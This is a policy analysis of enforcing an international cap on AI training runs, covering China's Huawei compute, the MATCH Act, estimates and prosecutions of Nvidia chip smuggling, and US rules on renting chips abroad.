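China would be outside an allied agreement and can already exceed either cap with its own chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. The site could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about 7 hours and one of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, using 16-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. If Huawei's software limited the chips to a quarter of peak speed, the larger run would take about two months.

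The data centre has only 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. That gap is reassuring for American officials who want to stay ahead, but it does not help to enforce a fixed cap. China's limited chip production would start to seriously constrain training runs only at around 10^28 FLOP. At half of peak speed, such a run would occupy Huawei's entire 2026 output for more than four months, assuming every chip was suitable for training. Members of an allied agreement with a much lower cap could not rely on chip shortages to make China respect it. Shortages could still limit how many large runs China does at once and how far beyond the cap it goes.

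China could also supply other non-members. With 1% of Huawei's 2026 output, or 8,800 H100-equivalents, a buyer could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 32 hours and 10^26 FLOP in a little over four months. Less than 6% of that output would match the 50,000 H100s that the AI Diffusion Rule allowed a typical country over three years. In the model of why states join, China could therefore replace the whole loss for a few small countries, but not for every country at once.

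These exports would leave Chinese AI developers with fewer chips, because Chinese technology companies already want more Ascend chips than Huawei can make. Beijing might still accept that loss to weaken an agreement directed against it, or to win a useful ally.

### The MATCH Act

China still depends on foreign machines, so an allied agreement would slow its chipmaking most by removing the differences between supplier countries' rules. American companies may not service their machines in China's advanced chip factories, but the Netherlands and Japan still let ASML and Tokyo Electron service theirs, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. Members of Congress from both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026 to make the allies follow American rules.

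As amended in the House, the bill would impose a countrywide ban on selling China the DUV lithography machines that SMIC uses for its 7-nanometre chips. It also names five Chinese companies: SMIC, Huawei, CXMT and the chipmakers YMTC and Hua Hong. Applications to sell chipmaking equipment to any of their factories or affiliates would face a presumption of denial. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reported that the sponsors want to stop these companies from buying machines for older factories and then moving them to advanced ones.

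Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its foreign direct product rule to their companies. The wait would give Chinese companies time to buy what they could, as they did in 2023.

Servicing existing chipmaking machines may matter more than selling new ones. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep engineers at Chinese factories full-time to adjust machines and replace worn parts. Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year without this help. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers are Chinese and could do the same job for another employer. Spare parts would be harder to replace than the engineers, although a Beijing company could perhaps supply the lasers for lithography machines. Congress has softened a provision that would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines, so the company would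 instead need American permission.

The MATCH Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate had included it in its version of the annual defence bill, along with bills on chip sales to China and on tracking exported chips. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that Beijing had objected to the plan by July. In November the Trump administration commented on technical details of the bill but did not endorse it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. Maggie Eastland then reported in Business Standard that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, had agreed to include all three measures in the final text. Congress still had to pass that text, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

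The act would settle much of the equipment question in advance for an allied agreement, though by threatening allies rather than persuading them. It could hinder a US–China agreement, because a president could not lift controls that Congress had written into law. An American negotiator who wanted to offer China lithography machines in return for inspections would first need Congress to change the law.

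### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics argue that export controls give Chinese chipmakers customers they could not otherwise have won. A Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to choose slower domestic ones with worse software. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model so that the model would run well on Huawei's Ascend chips.

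Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that Chinese chip production sped up while the controls were in force. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes Chinese advances as a rational response to being cut off, citing the phone that Huawei released in 2023 despite American restrictions. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said since at least May 2025 that Chinese companies are filling the space that American companies left (TechCentral, *Nvidia CEO says China is catching up fast in AI chip race*, 2025), but he has a commercial interest in selling chips.

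Revenue is weak evidence of self-sufficiency, however, because much of Huawei's growth depended on foreign parts. Epoch AI cites a teardown of the 910C that found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. It estimates that only 16% of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will contain Chinese HBM. China was also trying to build these industries before the 2022 controls, so some of the recent growth would probably have happened without them. King's College London traces China's national AI plan to 2017 and describes a newer state fund of about $138 billion for technologies that include chips.

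The two sides are partly talking about different controls. A ban on finished AI chips creates demand for Chinese ones, while bans on lithography machines and HBM limit how many Chinese companies can make. The best evidence of delay comes from the bans on machines and memory. SMIC remains stuck at the 7-nanometre level, and Huawei has had to design a major product around a shortage of HBM. Equipment bans can also backfire where China is close to replacing the foreign product. ChinaTalk expects the MATCH Act to speed up the use of Chinese etching and deposition machines, which are already at or near the level that advanced chips require.

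Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without the controls, but they have most likely made China more determined to make its own chips and lengthened the time it will need to do so at scale. Better software could shorten that time. Epoch AI points out that as Chinese developers do more of their work on Huawei's Ascend chips, they will find software faults that Huawei can fix, which is how Nvidia's software became so good.

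If China could end a chip ban by joining a training-run agreement and accepting inspections, it would have less reason to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on its own factories, provided it believed the offer. China would have reason to doubt such an offer under an allied agreement, so members should expect it to keep building its own industry. They could count on China being short of lithography machines until about 2030, but high-bandwidth memory (HBM) may stop being its main constraint by 2028.

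## Smuggling and diversion of finished chips

Shortages of chipmaking machines and memory limit how many chips China can make, but Chinese buyers also get chips made elsewhere. Some arrive through diversion, in which a legally sold item goes to a buyer, place or use that its licence does not allow. The median estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Members of an agreement to limit training runs would also have to deal with smuggling and diversion, though perhaps with different buyers.

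### How chips reach barred buyers

A barred buyer can't order from Nvidia or a server maker, so an intermediary orders for it. Indictments and official statements describe both shell companies and real data-centre operators in this role. The intermediary tells the seller that it will use the servers itself in a country where they are allowed. The servers then pass through one or more third countries before brokers send them to the real customer. Sometimes an operator installs the servers where it promised to and resells them later. American law requires permission for that resale too, but BIS may never hear of it.

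C4ADS (2026), a Washington research group that studies illicit trade, used public records to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months.

The trade is fairly open inside China because reselling these chips is legal there. Epoch AI cites Wall Street Journal reporters who found more than 70 distributors in 2024, many of them selling a few dozen chips a month. A seller told the New York Times about a single order for 2,000 chips.

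Black-market prices can be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Sixteen H100s cost $500,000, so an ordinary eight-chip server costs about $250,000, and smugglers can mark it up by $125,000 to $250,000. The markup on a thousand H100s would total $16 million to $31 million before expenses.

### Estimates of the total

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the best-known early estimates of chip smuggling. CNAS (2023) guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled AI chips into China that year, or possibly a few thousand. It thought most of the smugglers were independent entrepreneurs and expected larger, better organised operations to follow.

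Less than two years later, CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) concluded that smuggling had probably grown enough to significantly undermine the American controls. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

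CNAS multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. Epoch AI uses nearly the same inputs for 2024: 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the midpoints of these ranges on a logarithmic scale, about 75 sellers and 1,560 chips, gives 117,000 chips. The total ranges from fewer than 8,000 chips using the low ends to 1.8 million using the high ends. Most of that spread comes from sales per seller, which researchers know mainly from what dealers told reporters.

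Epoch AI adds a second method, which starts where chips leave legitimate sellers. It lists the cases that prosecutors and journalists have alleged, which total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then reduces this figure for allegations that may be false and scales it up for smuggling that nobody noticed. A simplified version, using rough midpoints of Epoch AI's ranges, shows how this works:

| Step | H100-equivalents |
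|---|---|
| Super Micro case: 141,000 alleged, of which half to all reached China | 106,000 |
| Megaspeed: 111,000 apparently missing, of which none to all reached China | 56,000 |
| All other cases | 30,000 |
| Total after removing a fifth for inaccurate allegations | 154,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 25% | 614,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation repeatedly draws each of these quantities at random from its range and gives a median of 530,000. The result depends most on the detection rate, for which there is no direct evidence. Epoch AI relies on research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where authorities catch about a quarter to a third of cases, and allows for anything from 10% to 80%. In the simplified version, a 10% rate would give 1.5 million and an 80% rate 192,000.

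The sellers method gives a median of 700,000 for the same period, and Epoch AI blends the two results into one estimate of 660,000.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000 to 599,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000 to 419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

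The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it seems, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI used CNAS's model of the resale market. Epoch AI's estimate is higher partly because Epoch AI assumed that smugglers moved more of Nvidia's newer and faster chips. All three estimates cover only chips that entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. This is consistent with large-scale smuggling but doesn't prove it, because two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, one country may record where goods were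 made and the other only their next stop.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

Very little of the total is backed by an admission or a verdict. The clearest case is Hao Global, a Texas company that pleaded guilty in 2025. From the plea agreement, Epoch AI counts 1,776 H100s in that case as having reached China, about 1% of the chips in its list of allegations.

The largest prosecution concerns servers made by Super Micro, a Californian company. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with the company, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert at least $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through a Southeast Asian intermediary and Taiwan (Mint, *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*). The indictment does not charge Super Micro itself.

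The only specific figure the indictment gives for servers that reached China is $510 million worth in April and May 2025. It also alleges that most of the servers the intermediary ordered were sent on to China, so Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion worth arrived there. Epoch AI estimated the number of chips from their price and likely mix of models, so the number is uncertain even if every allegation is true.

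In another case, Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reported the arrest of a California technology company's owner, whom the Justice Department accuses of helping to smuggle more than $300 million in servers.

Singapore has prosecuted its own cases involving servers as fraud against the suppliers. It charged three men in February 2025 and a fourth person in April 2026. Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) announced further charges in July. By then, the police had seized or frozen assets worth more than 56 million Singapore dollars. Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026) reported more charges in November.

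| Case | Value of hardware | Number of chips | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | $2.5 billion | About 80,000, or 141,000 H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's estimate | Three people charged; unproven |
| California company owner | Over $300 million | Not given | Arrested and accused; unproven |
| Singapore server fraud | About $140 million, by Epoch AI's count | About 5,600 H100s | Five people and six companies charged |
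| Hao Global | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China | Guilty plea |

According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce and Justice departments say prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. The departments also say export-control fines have risen 18-fold since the Biden administration, but that figure covers all controlled goods, and a few large settlements can raise it without preventing any chip smuggling.

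### Megaspeed

The most prominent investigation, into the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, has led to no announced charges. Epoch AI cites press reports that Megaspeed, founded in 2023, had imported at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, containing at least 136,000 chips. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as "missing". They could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or on their way to a site, so Epoch AI allows for anywhere from none to all of them having reached China.

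The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring systems picked up signs of possible diversion. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the following month. On 24 June 2025, BIS agents checked Megaspeed's site and interviewed Alice Huang, a former chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

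Singapore's own inquiry began in February 2025 and concerned possible false declarations to server suppliers. The companies involved had sent their servers through Singapore to Malaysia, and police were investigating where the servers went next. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reported that police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offences over the server purchases. They gave her a warning for understating her role in the company and barred her from returning. Megaspeed and six other people remain under investigation.

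In November 2026 the US government put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List. The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist* quotes the official reason as a "significant risk" that the companies are involved in diversion or will become involved. A committee of officials made this judgement about risk, which needs much less evidence than a conviction. One of the seven companies, Apex, belongs to the Chinese technology group Alibaba. According to Eastern Eye's *US blacklists Megaspeed at centre of Nvidia scandal*, Alibaba replied that Apex had never diverted restricted chips and would challenge the decision.

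Reuters obtained internal Megaspeed records that list about $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, but that total includes deposits, amendments and overlapping deals (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its 'policy is to comply'*). Reuters found nothing in the records to show that hardware had reached China. Some of the largest entries are deposits from Apex under an agreement to use chips in data centres abroad, which is not smuggling and was generally legal at the time.

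The case became a political scandal because Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, admitted to a relationship with Alice Huang, whom US officials reportedly suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China denies this. In early December, The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* reported that prosecutors were treating Nvidia as a witness and that their investigations could end without charges. No court or government had publicly found that Megaspeed sent a chip to China.

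### Why enforcement catches little

BIS is small for the work it has to do. It controls exports of everything from machine tools to missile parts with fewer than 600 staff and a budget of about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, up from $191 million the year before. The servers in the Super Micro case alone were worth ten times its 2026 budget. In 2023 BIS had one officer stationed abroad to check buyers across Southeast Asia and Australasia.

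It therefore relies on the companies that sell the chips to check who is buying. Nvidia and the server makers know their customers better than officials do, but each doubtful order they refuse costs them revenue. They also usually lose track of a chip after the first or second sale. The Megaspeed case shows how slowly company and government checks can work together. Nvidia cut Megaspeed off a month after officials asked for its records, but the investigation had begun the year before, and the Entity List decision that bound every other supplier came 17 months later.

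Transit countries have even less reason to look closely at chip shipments. Shipping and data centres bring them business, while the benefit of keeping chips from China goes mostly to the United States. Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs said in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) that the country "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries". Singapore acts only if someone also breaks its own law, for example by lying to a supplier.

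Fortune (2025) reported that Washington had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. In July 2025, under American pressure, Malaysia began to require permits for exporting American AI chips. In November 2026 the United States extended its own licence requirement to five higher-risk countries.

Even willing governments can struggle to work together. The Straits Times' *What is Super Micro, the firm named in Singapore’s AI chips probe?* reported Singapore's complaint that American authorities had given it little information about Super Micro despite repeated requests since September 2025. Singapore also said the company had cooperated only to a limited extent, which Super Micro disputes.

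An agreement to limit training runs could solve part of this enforcement problem. If Singapore joined, it would have promised to enforce the export controls, which would no longer be another country's unilateral policy. The agreement could also require members to share evidence. It would not by itself give customs offices more staff or sellers a reason to turn away profitable orders, so members would probably also need to set minimum fines and customs budgets.

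Enforcement would still tend to come late. Epoch AI points out that detecting smuggling is easier than intercepting it, because police who catch a smuggler once will often find records of earlier shipments. Prosecutors can then punish the smuggler, but the chips from those earlier shipments are usually beyond their reach and can keep training models for years. Location checks built into the chips could give earlier warning.

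### What leaked chips could train

The conversion used earlier assumes that an H100 performs about 10^15 useful operations per second. If a non-member gathered its smuggled chips in one cluster, the times would be:

| Smuggled H100s in one cluster | Share of Epoch AI's 660,000 | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.15% | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 1.5% | 28 hours | 116 days |
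| 100,000 | 15% | 3 hours | 12 days |

The 1,776 chips in the Hao Global case could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The chips from this one small, admitted case would therefore have been enough to exceed the MIRI draft's cap, although they would hardly have affected the technology race between the United States and China.

A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival cares about the rival's share of computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate puts smuggled chips at about 3% of the world's stock, which leaves the American lead largely intact. Smuggling on that scale also matters less each year if American companies keep adding chips faster than smugglers do. Under a fixed cap on training runs, smuggling matters if it lets any one non-member gather enough chips for a single run above the cap. The number of chips needed for that run stays the same however many the members have.

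Suppose members wanted to make sure that no non-member could finish a run at the cap within a year. The largest stock they could allow it is

chips = total FLOP / (10^15 FLOP/s × 31.5 million seconds)

This gives about 3,200 H100s for a cap of 10^26 FLOP and 32 for a cap of 10^24. Nvidia is expected to supply 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. To enforce the looser cap, members would have to let fewer than about one in 7,000 of these leak to any one non-member. The stricter cap would require fewer than about one in 700,000, which no export control on a mass-produced good has come close to achieving.

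Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a MIRI paper, argues more generally that even if governments can track most of the world's chips, the rest may be enough for a large unmonitored training run. Aarne and Petrie (2025) are less worried. In *Part III*, they study agreements that rely on security hardware built into AI chips, and expect that small amounts of unregistered computing power would probably not stop governments from controlling the most powerful models.

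The two papers differ partly because they address different limits. If the aim is to control the few frontier models, which Barnett says may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, a few hundred smuggled or diverted chips are harmless. They matter much more under a cap as low as 10^24 FLOP. Aarne and Petrie themselves treat large stockpiles of unregulated chips as a threat to any agreement that tries to enforce global rules.

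### From scattered chips to a working cluster

The table assumes that someone has already collected the chips and made them work together. The roughly 466,000 smuggled chips in Epoch AI's estimate went to many buyers, often in orders of a few hundred or fewer. Training across scattered sites is possible but harder. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities would take about seven months to reach 10^24 FLOP, even if they were all as fast as H100s and in one room.

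A large run also needs fast switches and cables between the servers. Smuggled stock may mix older and newer models, and the faster chips then spend time waiting for the slower ones. Suppose these problems cut performance from half of the theoretical peak to an eighth. Then 1,000 H100s would take about 46 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, and 10,000 would take about 15 months to reach 10^26. The time and cost of either run would roughly quadruple, but only the larger one would become difficult.

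Electricity use also makes large clusters harder to hide than small ones. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. A cluster of 100,000 would use 140 megawatts, as much as a fair-sized town, and would need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites could see. A cluster of 1,000 would use 1.4 megawatts and could fit inside an ordinary commercial building.

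Maintenance matters mainly for long runs. In 2024, Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would have about five interruptions, and a run of 10^26 about 550. Most interruptions need only a restart, but some need new parts, which a smuggler's customer can't order from the manufacturer. Blacklisting an operator such as Megaspeed also cuts off some of its replacements.

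Together, these obstacles could make a leak of several thousand chips tolerable under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, especially if the chips are spread among many owners. They give little protection under a cap of 10^24 FLOP. A government could buy 1,000 H100s on the black market for roughly $47 million to $62 million, which almost any state can afford.

The buyers of smuggled chips would depend on the kind of agreement. Under an allied agreement, China would remain the main customer, and existing smuggling routes would still serve it. Under a US–China agreement, Chinese companies could import chips legally, so most of today's smuggling would disappear. The remaining buyers would be fewer and poorer, but some would need only a thousand chips.

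A US–China agreement would also have to deal with the chips already smuggled into China. Barnett notes that smuggled chips often lack formal records, and that each state would have to convince its rivals that it was not hiding a significant number. The Chinese government may not know where all of them are. Since owning and reselling them is not a crime in China, the government could order holders to register them, and the US could help by promising not to prosecute or blacklist those who did.

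## Renting chips across borders

A non-member can train a model on chips in another country by using them over a network, which is called remote access. A company can rent servers in a foreign data centre, upload its training data, run the job and download the finished model. The chips stay where the exporter said they would, so a control on shipments doesn't prevent this.

Training a model on rented chips abroad requires moving little data across the border. A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP, where a token is a piece of text a little shorter than a word. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would take about 10^24 FLOP. The text would fit on one large hard drive, and the finished parameters, at two bytes each, would take up 140 gigabytes, which is less than many phones can hold.

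Renting chips for a run is also much cheaper than buying them. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 11,600 H100-days, or about 278,000 H100-hours. At $3 an hour per chip, renting would cost roughly $830,000, while a thousand H100s cost some $31 million to buy and far more on the black market. Many companies and universities could afford to break a strict cap this way. A run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $83 million at the same price.

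### How much computing Chinese companies rent

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly appeared among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The article attributes this mainly to data centres built to serve Chinese customers, and partly to smuggling.

Estimates of how many chips Chinese companies rent abroad are very rough. ChinaTalk's figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents for China includes these chips. Epoch AI's estimate that 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents made up a third of China's computing power implies a total of about 2 million. If Epoch's total excludes chips rented abroad, the difference suggests that Chinese companies rent about 800,000, or more than a quarter of what they use. That would be about a fifth of AI computing power outside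 the United States and China, which is plausible. But ChinaTalk's range is wide, so the true number could be far from 800,000.

### The law before November 2026

Since 2023, American rules have required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that the requirement covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau headquartered*, 2026). The rules were much less clear on whether a Malaysian company needed a licence to receive H100s and rent them to a Chinese customer.

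BIS had advised cloud companies that selling computing power was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, but it became more cautious in May 2025. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a policy statement in which BIS advised exporters to treat the training of models for Chinese companies in rented data centres as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. The statement did not affect most ordinary renting.

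Congress considered a clearer answer in the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS restrict foreign adversaries' use of controlled technology through cloud services. The House passed the bill by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but it had not become law when BIS issued its own rule in November.

### Section 744.24, step by step

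The November rule adds section 744.24 to the export regulations. It requires a licence to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran.

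Suppose an American company wants to sell 2,000 H100s to a data centre in Poland. Poland isn't on the list of countries for which exporters need a licence, so the company has to find out who will rent the chips. It must get information about the centre's customer checks, including whether anyone in an embargoed country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. If the centre doesn't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use unless it resolves the doubt before shipping.

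If the checks reveal no such customers, the exporter can ship without a licence. But it must tell the Polish company that a later change could require one, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. If the centre later rented 1,000 of the chips to a Chinese company, BIS would treat the change of use as a new transfer within Poland, and the Polish company would need a licence even though no chip had moved.

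The limit of 12 million TPP applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones, which are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole". A network connection is enough to link them. An operator therefore can't avoid the rule by giving a Chinese customer 500 H100s in each of two buildings that work as one system.

BIS also closed some indirect routes. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that the rule covers a customer from an unrestricted country if it trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. The rule also covers American chips inside foreign-made servers, however small their share of the server's value.

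A data centre that was already renting out this much computing power to covered companies has until 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November, to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case. This is more lenient than its policy on selling chips directly to Chinese companies, which is still a presumption of denial for the best chips.

In the rule's preamble BIS also gives a broad reading of the 2023 control. It says that exporting "for an entity" includes exporting to a data centre where a covered company is the main remote user, with more than half of the computing power. The two tests catch different arrangements:

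| Size of foreign data centre | H100s rented to one Chinese company | Over 12 million TPP? | Over half of the centre? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 | No | Yes |
| 10,000 H100s | 700 | No | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 | Yes | No |
| 10,000 H100s | 6,000 | Yes | Yes |

A Chinese company could rent the 700 chips in the second row without triggering either test. It could also rent from a data centre inside the United States, because chips installed there have never been exported. National Law Review notes that the rule's text doesn't cover such centres.

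### Five countries and several exceptions

The rule separately requires a licence for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever will use them. Bureau of Industry and Security officials consider the risk of diversion there higher than normal, and the Commerce Department can add more countries. Governments that tolerate evasion could also face consequences under the rule, including import restrictions and tighter chip licensing.

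In these five countries, buyers with American headquarters or an American parent need no licence if the exporter reports each month on what it sent and to whom. An American company that runs a data centre in Johor can therefore import chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor. But the exemption doesn't extend to section 744.24, so both companies need a licence to rent large amounts of computing power to a Chinese customer.

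In July 2026 the US government let the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies receive advanced chips without a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates*. The announcement cited a military partnership and promises of matching investment in American data centres. Other buyers in the Emirates need a licence, but their applications have a presumption of approval. According to Legal 500, the new data-centre control still applies to all of them.

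The main exception to section 744.24 applies when a data centre provides computing power only for a commercial recommender system, the software that chooses which products or videos to show someone, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations, and software that generates text, images or other new content doesn't qualify. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns that the preamble seems to contradict the exception by requiring operators that serve recommender systems to have a licence after 90 days.

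### Objections to the rule

Lawyers for the industry dispute BIS's authority to issue parts of the rule. American export law covers goods, software and technology, and a customer who rents a chip receives none of these. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had pressed for the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. BIS can reply that it is attaching a condition to the export of a chip, much as it already restricts chips for use in weapons. That argument is strongest for new shipments and weakest for a foreign company that bought its chips years ago and now changes customers.

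Companies also complain that BIS changed the rules retroactively. Under its new reading of the 2023 control, some data centres have been breaking the law for three years by serving mainly Chinese customers, even though BIS had publicly said that computing services were not controlled. National Law Review mocks the idea that this new restriction existed all along. BIS now encourages companies in that position to report themselves, and Katten advises them to see a lawyer first.

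Other objections are practical. Nobody outside BIS knows how it will decide case-by-case applications, or what happens to a data centre that applies in time and gets no answer within 90 days. Law firms also describe the threshold differently. WilmerHale counts all the covered companies at a site together, while Katten advises operators to track each customer group separately. Ten unrelated Chinese customers with 100 H100s each would exceed the limit by the first method and stay far below it by the second.

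Host states have reason to object to being singled out. They attracted data centres with cheap land and power, but their own companies now need licences that American companies nearby do not. Singapore had already said that it does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Malaysia has partly aligned itself with US policy. Its trade minister announced in November that data centres must disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

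China has opposed the American chip controls since they began, and restricting rentals gives it another argument. The chips never enter China, and the company using them may be a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary serving foreign customers. The United States is then regulating a deal between, say, a Thai data center and a Thai-registered customer because of who owns the customer. A treaty would partly answer this objection, because Thailand would have agreed to the restriction, but the objection would remain for companies from countries that had not joined.

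### Twelve million TPP and a fixed cap

The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 H100s, less than half of what the AI Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer import each year without a licence. On the standard conversion, 750 H100s would take about 15 days to perform 10^24 FLOP (11,600 H100-days / 750) and a little over four years to perform 10^26.

The threshold is reasonable for a government trying to stay ahead of China. No company could keep up with the frontier on 750 H100s, and a lower threshold would add paperwork for thousands of small customers. But a customer just below the threshold could exceed the MIRI draft's cap in its first two weeks, and about 23 more times in the first year.

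To keep any one non-member from finishing a run at the cap within a year, members would have to hold its rented chips to the same limits as smuggled ones:

| Cap on a training run | Time for 750 H100s | Most H100s allowed | Equivalent TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 15 days | 32 | 0.5 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4.2 years | 3,200 | 51 million |

The American threshold is about 24 times too high for the strict cap and a quarter of what the loose cap requires. Members with a cap of 10^26 FLOP could adopt it almost unchanged if they added up what each customer rented from different companies.

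Lowering the TPP threshold would not be enough for the strict cap, because TPP measures how fast the rented chips are, not how long the customer has them. A company that rents 1,000 H100s for a day needs a licence even though it performs about 9 × 10^22 FLOP, well under the cap, while one that keeps 700 for a year performs about 2 × 10^25 FLOP and may not need one. An agreement that caps operations should limit chip-hours, which data centres already record for billing.

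The reporting threshold would have to be low. The MIRI draft requires reports of runs above 10^22 FLOP, or about 2,800 H100-hours, which would cost about $8,300 at $3 an hour. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so checking customers at this scale is possible, but it would cover many small companies and university laboratories.

The restrictions would also need to apply to companies based in non-member states, rather than those based in embargoed countries. Under a US–China agreement, a Chinese company could rent freely within the cap, and Chinese data centres would have to check their own customers. Members would need to apply the rules to data centres at home as well, since a company from a non-member state could otherwise use a data centre in Virginia to rent chips it was barred from renting in Johor.

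### What a data-centre operator can see

An operator knows which chips a customer has rented and for how long, even if it knows nothing about the work, so it can calculate the most computation the customer could have done. A hundred H100s running for 30 days at their theoretical peak perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, so a customer with that contract can't have broken a cap of 10^24 FLOP on those machines alone.

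The operator can use the calculation to clear small customers quickly, but many others remain in doubt. At peak speed, 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. Many ordinary companies use more computing power than that to run chatbots or search tools. This is inference, which doesn't breach a training cap, so the operator must then distinguish training from inference.

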